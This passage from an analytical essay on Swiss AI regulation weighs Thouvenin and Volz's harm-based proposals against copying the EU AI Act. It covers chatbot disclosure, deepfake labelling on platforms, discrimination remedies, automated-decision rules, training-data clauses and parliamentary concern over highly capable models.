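Thouvenin and Volz say that EU data protection law has had this effect for years, but cite no study for it. Their other example is Meta, the owner of Facebook, which announced in July 2024 that it would not release a new AI model in the EU because of unpredictable regulation. But this suggests that EU rules can deter large firms too, which might leave more room for smaller ones. The announcement also concerned a general model rather than a high-risk system, so it offers little evidence about the duties they consider most expensive.

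The authors acknowledge that small firms face lower maximum fines, but think even these could keep such firms out of the EU. If the Zurich company has a turnover of €4 million, the maximum fine for breaking the high-risk rules is €120,000, which would hurt a healthy company but not usually ruin it. The cost of compliance is probably the bigger deterrent, because every provider has to pay it, while only those who break the rules risk a fine.

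Exporters bear most of these costs under the EU's Act, whatever Switzerland does. Only the costs that a Swiss copy would add count against it, and these would fall mainly on the Bern company and on Swiss employers who use AI. A Swiss copy could also set lower fines. Thouvenin and Volz's own point about exporters therefore weakens their argument about costs, but not their concern that small firms would find it harder to start in their home market.

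### What separate rules would cost

Separate rules have costs too. The Zurich company would need advice on two laws and might have to keep two sets of documents. Thouvenin and Volz address this with the condition that Swiss rules must not contradict those of the EU or of other important markets. The condition is modest, because rules can differ without contradicting each other. The company could not comply with both laws if Swiss law required it to delete test data that the EU required it to keep, but it could give applicants an extra notice required only by Swiss law, at some expense.

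Many Swiss businesses want more than that and told OFCOM that there should be no "Swiss finish", meaning that Swiss rules should neither differ from the EU's nor go further. Taken literally, this would also rule out the extra notice. The Federal Act on Technical Barriers to Trade already requires lawmakers to align technical regulations with those of Switzerland's most important trading partners.

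The EU's technical standards will also matter in Switzerland. In slides from October 2024, Thouvenin and Nadja Braun Binder, a law professor in Basel, listed this among the arguments against copying the Act, presumably because the standards will reach Switzerland even without a Swiss AI Act. But the standards also reduce the freedom that a separate law would bring. OFCOM expects Switzerland to need them in civil aviation and in road and rail transport, and to adjust its own laws and ordinances to them. Swiss buyers in other fields may ask for them too. An important customer could then insist that the Bern company meet the EU standard for hiring software, although no Swiss law requires it.

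Copying the Act would not remove all legal uncertainty, however. Switzerland would have to follow quickly whenever the Commission added a high-risk use, or its copy would go out of date. Because of the 2026 amendments, a Swiss law based on the 2024 text would already need new dates, new prohibitions and different rules for machinery.

### The federal analysis and the business federation

The slides also list low effort as an argument for copying the Act, since Switzerland could simply "copy paste" it. The Federal Office of Justice found that this would be much harder. The Act refers throughout to EU product laws, so a Swiss version would have to replace or adapt these references. Its rules also apply to public bodies in fields that Swiss federal law can't regulate. For example, software that assesses which level of education a pupil should have is high-risk under the Act, but a federal law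 couldn't cover the parts of education left to the cantons.

In its 2025 study, OFCOM compared copying the Act with two other options. Copying it would give Swiss companies the same conditions as their EU competitors but subject them to heavier regulation. Continuing to regulate sector by sector would deal with problems where they arise, but could produce conflicting solutions and leave gaps on issues such as transparency. Most of the 41 federal offices that answered a survey thought a purely sectoral approach insufficient. The middle option, ratifying the convention without copying the Act, would allow common rules on issues such as transparency. OFCOM also pointed out that the consequences of updating the MRA, or of failing to, will follow under any of the options. This supports Thouvenin and Volz, because it means that copying the Act does not by itself determine market access.

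The business federation Economiesuisse also sides with them. In *KI in der Schweiz* (economiesuisse, 2023), it rejected any law specifically on AI, especially one on the EU model, and accepted only selective and flexible changes to existing laws. It later wrote that the Act contains inspiring ideas but is not a template to simply copy, and that the Swiss approach should be compatible with the rules of the main trading partners, above all the EU. OFCOM heard similar criticism from companies, but found no single view across the Swiss economy.

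Economiesuisse also supports the new package with the EU because it believes the existing agreements will erode otherwise. The two positions are compatible for hiring software but may conflict for lifts, toys and medical devices, since the updated MRA that the federation wants could oblige Switzerland to adopt the Act's requirements for those products.

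## How would his Swiss rules differ from the Act?

### Starting from the harm

Thouvenin and Volz want Swiss law to start from the concrete harm or legal disadvantage that a person can suffer, whatever technology causes it. They see discrimination, manipulation, data protection, transparency and liability as the main problems. Swiss law already has general rules for many such cases. Article 28 of the Civil Code protects a person's "personality", which includes physical integrity, privacy and honour. General tort law lets people claim damages, and the Federal Act on Data Protection (FADP) governs the use of personal data. Parliament would add to these rules where they fall short.

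Under Thouvenin's rules, a company could start selling hiring software without a risk class or a conformity assessment, so rejected applicants would depend largely on being able to win a case later. The 2024 article makes proposals on discrimination, data protection and transparency, where its authors saw the greatest need, but works out no rules on liability. The omission is awkward because they criticise the Act for giving victims no claim to damages.

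### What the AI Convention requires

Because the Federal Council has decided to ratify the AI Convention, the Swiss rules must satisfy it too. Thouvenin thinks the convention requires very little of private parties. Under Article 3, states must apply the convention to public authorities that use AI, but they only have to address the risks and effects of private parties' use. Article 1 limits the convention's aim to making AI compatible with fundamental rights, democracy and the rule of law. In Switzerland, fundamental rights generally bind only the state, and the state is responsible for upholding the rule of law.

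He concludes that Switzerland has to regulate private parties in only two situations. One is where a fundamental right binds them directly, which he thinks is probably true only of equal pay for women and men. The other is where their conduct affects how democracy functions, and he has the media and large online platforms in mind.

On this reading, the convention does not require Switzerland to do anything about a private employer whose software rejects people because of their origin. That seems too narrow, because Article 3 refers to risks from private use of AI, and a state can address these by passing a law that protects applicants, even if its constitution does not bind employers. Thouvenin expects parliament to consider equality and the ban on discrimination when it implements the convention, but only in the few areas where he thinks the convention requires rules. He acknowledges that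 Swiss scholars disagree about which fundamental rights bind private parties directly.

The narrow reading of the convention matters less than it might, because he wants parliament to go further where that is useful. His proposals on automated decisions and training data have no basis in the convention. He is more reluctant about a general duty on companies to explain how their AI systems work. Such a duty would restrict their economic freedom and expose trade secrets, and he doubts that the public interest could justify it. He can see a case for specific duties in fields such as medical devices, drones and critical infrastructure.

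He also supports part of a draft law on communication platforms and search engines, which the government published in October 2025. That part would require large platforms to disclose the main criteria they use to recommend content and how they weight them, whether or not they use AI.

| Problem | EU law | Thouvenin's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | Developers must let people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious | A similar duty for any machine, in the FADP |
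| AI-generated content | Providers mark synthetic content; deployers disclose deepfakes and some texts | No general duty; large platforms label inauthentic content of political or social relevance |
| Discrimination | Bias checks for high-risk systems; equality directives give victims a claim | Three options for covering private parties |
| Automated decisions | Rules for fully automated decisions (GDPR); right to an explanation for many high-risk uses (AI Act) | Duty to inform people of "essentially" automated decisions |
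| Training data | Commission proposal to confirm that developers may rely on legitimate interests | Similar clause, if developers protect the data from extraction |

### Chatbots

Thouvenin largely agrees with the EU about chatbots. Article 50(1) of the Act and Article 15(2) of the AI Convention both require that people can tell when they are dealing with an AI system. He would add a similar duty to the FADP, next to the existing rule on automated decisions. If people can already tell from the circumstances, as with many customer service chatbots, the operator would not have to do anything. Otherwise it would have to design the conversation so that they can, for instance by having the chatbot say that it is a chatbot. It would need a separate notice, similar to a cookie banner, only if designing the conversation this way was impossible or made no sense.

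In 2024, he and Volz limited the duty to AI systems, although they were calling for technology-neutral rules. The 2026 version covers any machine. Suppose a shop's website has a chatbot called Laura that picks from replies an employee wrote in advance. Laura is probably not an AI system under the Act, because it infers nothing, but a customer could easily take it for a person. The Swiss rule would apply and would bind the shop, whereas Article 50(1) puts the duty on a chatbot's developer.

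Data protection law is an odd place for this rule, since a robot that serves food might not process any personal data. Thouvenin admits this but knows of no better statute.

### AI-generated content

The disagreement is greater over labels. In addition to the marking duty for providers, the Act requires deployers to disclose deepfakes (Article 50(4)). They must also disclose AI-written texts that inform the public about matters of public interest, unless the texts go through editorial control and someone takes responsibility for publishing them. The Federal Office of Justice has suggested that a general labelling duty, including for private parties, could make sense in Switzerland.

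Thouvenin rejects a general duty to label AI-generated content. He argues that the convention's drafters relied on assumptions from 2022 to 2024, and that most people no longer assume a person made what they see. He can imagine people voluntarily labelling human work instead, as they do with handmade goods. He also thinks the line between human and AI-generated work is too hard to draw. If someone drafts a speech, has a chatbot shorten it and then corrects the result, it is unclear whether the speech is AI-generated. The same problem remains unsolved in copyright law. Finally, he argues that a fake threatens democracy because it deceives people, not because someone made it with AI.

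The point about the line is strong against a label for all AI content, but weaker against the Act, which, as he notes, imposes duties only in certain situations. The point about habit is less convincing. He cites studies which found that people struggle to tell AI content from human work, so voters who know that fakes exist still can't easily tell which videos are fake.

Thouvenin's position on labelling has changed. In 2024, he and Volz wanted no new labelling duty. They expected labels to fail with deepfakes, where labels would matter most, and preferred to educate the public. They left labelling in the media to the Swiss Press Council, under whose guidelines newsrooms should already label content made with AI. In 2026 he still leaves the media to the Press Council, but wants a binding duty for large platforms.

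Suppose that before a referendum, someone posts a fake video in which a minister admits that the official cost estimates are wrong. The platform's terms of use would require the uploader to label it. If the uploader didn't, and a user reported the video, the platform would have to check it and add the label itself. It would not have to search for fakes on its own initiative. The same duty would apply if the uploader had altered the video by hand.

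The EU's law on online platforms, the Digital Services Act, lists labelling in Article 35(1)(k) as one measure that very large platforms can take against systemic risks. Thouvenin's rule would cover less content but would be compulsory. He wants it in Switzerland's planned platform law, but the draft contains no such rule.

He concedes that "politically or socially relevant" is a vague test, but accepts this because a label is a mild measure. He expects platforms to add one when in doubt and sees no harm in that. But a label on a genuine video can also mislead voters, and a campaign could report its opponents' real videos to try to get them labelled. The duty would also probably not cover a deepfake of a fake doctor advertising a remedy. A company that used such a deepfake in the EU would have to disclose it, while in Switzerland a competitor or customer would have to rely on other law, such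 as the rules against unfair competition.

### Discrimination by private parties

Switzerland has few rules against discrimination by private parties, and they mainly concern sex and disability. Thouvenin and Volz describe three ways to close this gap. Each would apply whether the discrimination came from a prejudiced manager or a biased program.

1. Parliament could pass a general equal treatment act, possibly limited to fields such as work or consumer contracts. It would allow for justified differences in treatment and set a threshold of seriousness. It could also make discrimination easier to prove and lower the cost of suing.
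2. Parliament could add a principle to the FADP that processing personal data must not lead to discrimination. Deciding about people nearly always involves data about them, so this would cover most cases.
3. Courts could treat discrimination as a violation of personality under Article 28 of the Civil Code, since characteristics such as origin, sex and religion help define who a person is.

These options would work differently for the CV filter that marks people down for long commutes. Under an equal treatment act with an easier burden of proof, rejected applicants could point to the unequal shortlisting rates, and the employer would have to justify them. Under the FADP, the federal data protection commissioner could investigate even if nobody sued, but the employer could argue that an overriding interest justified the processing. Article 28 requires no new law, but it is the least certain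 option. The authors' argument for it concerns decisions based on a protected characteristic, and a long commute is not one. They also note that indirect discrimination has so far been relevant in Swiss case law only between the sexes, mainly over lower pay in typically female jobs.

They did not choose between the options in 2024, though they stressed that parliament could easily add the data protection principle. Thouvenin returned to the subject in a legal opinion for the federal commissions on women's issues (EKF) and against racism (EKR). *Schutz vor algorithmischer Diskriminierung* ("Protection against algorithmic discrimination"; Braun Binder, Thouvenin and colleagues, 2025) includes both the equal treatment act and the data protection principle among the possible measures.

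The opinion lists options, but the commissions drew firmer conclusions from it. In *Schutz vor algorithmischer Diskriminierung* (2025), the commissions (EKF/EKR) call an equal treatment act indispensable and also ask for the data protection principle. They want proceedings to be free for victims, and they want associations to be able to sue. Although they relied on Thouvenin's legal analysis, they also write that compulsory tests before a system goes on the market, the kind of check the Act requires, could be useful.

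In March 2026 he announced further articles on non-discrimination and supervision. Neither seems to have appeared by early December, so it is unclear which of the three options he now prefers and who he thinks should supervise AI outside data protection. Supervision is a pressing question because, as EKF/EKR point out, Article 26 of the AI Convention requires independent supervisory bodies.

### Automated decisions and training data

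Since September 2023, Article 21 of the FADP has required companies to tell people about decisions made exclusively by automated means that have legal consequences for them or affect them considerably. People can then state their view and ask for a human to review the decision, and under Article 25 they can ask for the logic behind it. Thouvenin observes that the rule has had little practical effect, because few companies leave such decisions entirely to a machine. An employee usually signs off, but people tend to follow a machine's suggestion (automation bias), especially when they are short of time or would have to justify departing from it. An employee who confirms 240 loan refusals in an eight-hour day, for example, has two minutes for each. If that counts as human involvement, the applicants have no special right to be told about the software.

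In 2024, Thouvenin and Volz suggested deleting the word "exclusively" from Article 21. In 2026, Thouvenin prefers to replace it with "essentially" (*im Wesentlichen*), because he thinks a rule for all partly automated decisions would cover far too many of them. It could include the decision of a loan officer who reads the whole file and glances at one computer-generated score. "Essentially" would exclude that decision but cover the employee's 240 refusals if the employee only approves them. The change may be smaller than it looks, because the 2024 article offered the deletion only as an example of how to widen the rule. The 2025 opinion had already proposed "essentially".

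Thouvenin has also come to doubt the duty itself. Private parties in Switzerland generally do not have to explain their decisions, and he found no reason in the legislative records why automated ones should be different. Companies usually comply through a general statement in their privacy policy, which most people don't read. Before parliament extends the duty to all partly automated decisions, he wants research on whether people notice this information and find it useful. He does not ask for similar evidence on chatbots, where it is enough for him that most people seem to want to know.

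His version would cover more decisions than the current law, but it would also require people to ask for information about a decision before they could state their view or demand a human review.

The word "essentially" leaves the company itself to judge first whether its employee made a real contribution, and an applicant cannot see how long the employee spent on the file. Article 86 of the Act is less exposed to this weakness because its right to an explanation can apply even if a person made the final decision. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, while the Swiss rule would cover any decision with serious enough effects.

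His proposal on training data mainly helps developers. The FADP allows companies to depart from some of its principles if they have an overriding interest, and lists examples of such interests. Thouvenin would add training AI models to the list, provided the developer takes adequate measures to stop anyone extracting personal data from the finished model. The 2024 proposal did not include that condition. He thinks such training is usually lawful already and wants the clause for legal certainty.

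### Checks before sale and the most capable models

Angela Müller, who now runs AlgorithmWatch in Zurich, argued for firmer regulation in a June 2026 interview with Heimann, *«KI ist keine unaufhaltsame Naturgewalt»* ("AI is not an unstoppable force of nature"). She wants companies to meet conditions before their AI products go on the market, and she wants further conditions for those who use the products. Her main concern is the power of companies such as Google, Microsoft and Meta. They supply the platforms, AI tools and software that schools, media and public authorities can hardly avoid, so they influence public opinion as well as markets. She blames intensive lobbying for the delay in Swiss regulation.

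Thouvenin does not seem to have replied to Müller directly. His earlier argument that heavy requirements favour large companies is a partial answer, and his platform rules would at least apply to some of the companies she names. But those rules concern what users see, and would not make a developer test a product before selling it. He and Müller therefore disagree on her demand that products meet conditions before they are sold.

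Some members of parliament are worried about a different problem, global AI risks. In October 2026, National Council members from all parliamentary groups called for these risks to be at the centre of the AI summit that Geneva will host in June 2027, according to Schurter (2026), in *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung*. A motion by the Social Democrat Linda de Ventura and 14 co-signatories asks the government to use the summit to start work on a binding international agreement on severe risks from especially capable AI. The Federal Council opposes the motion but shares some of the concern, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026). The National Council member Gerhard Andrey also wants the summit to produce results. In *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen*, Andrey (2026) argues that this is urgent because AI systems are quickly becoming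 more powerful.

These calls are about international rules, so they don't contradict Thouvenin's plan for Swiss law, but they point to a subject his proposals don't cover, the safety of the most capable models. The Act's chapter on general-purpose models requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. Thouvenin and Volz mention the chapter in their summary of the Act, but neither they nor the 2026 article discusses whether Switzerland needs anything similar.

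Whether to require testing of AI models before release is a hard question for an approach based on harms to individuals. If someone uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers, Swiss law can punish the attacker and give the hospital a claim, but the attacker may be abroad or have no money. Testing the model before its release might have prevented the attack. A technology-neutral duty to test would be difficult to write, because the danger comes from what the model can do.
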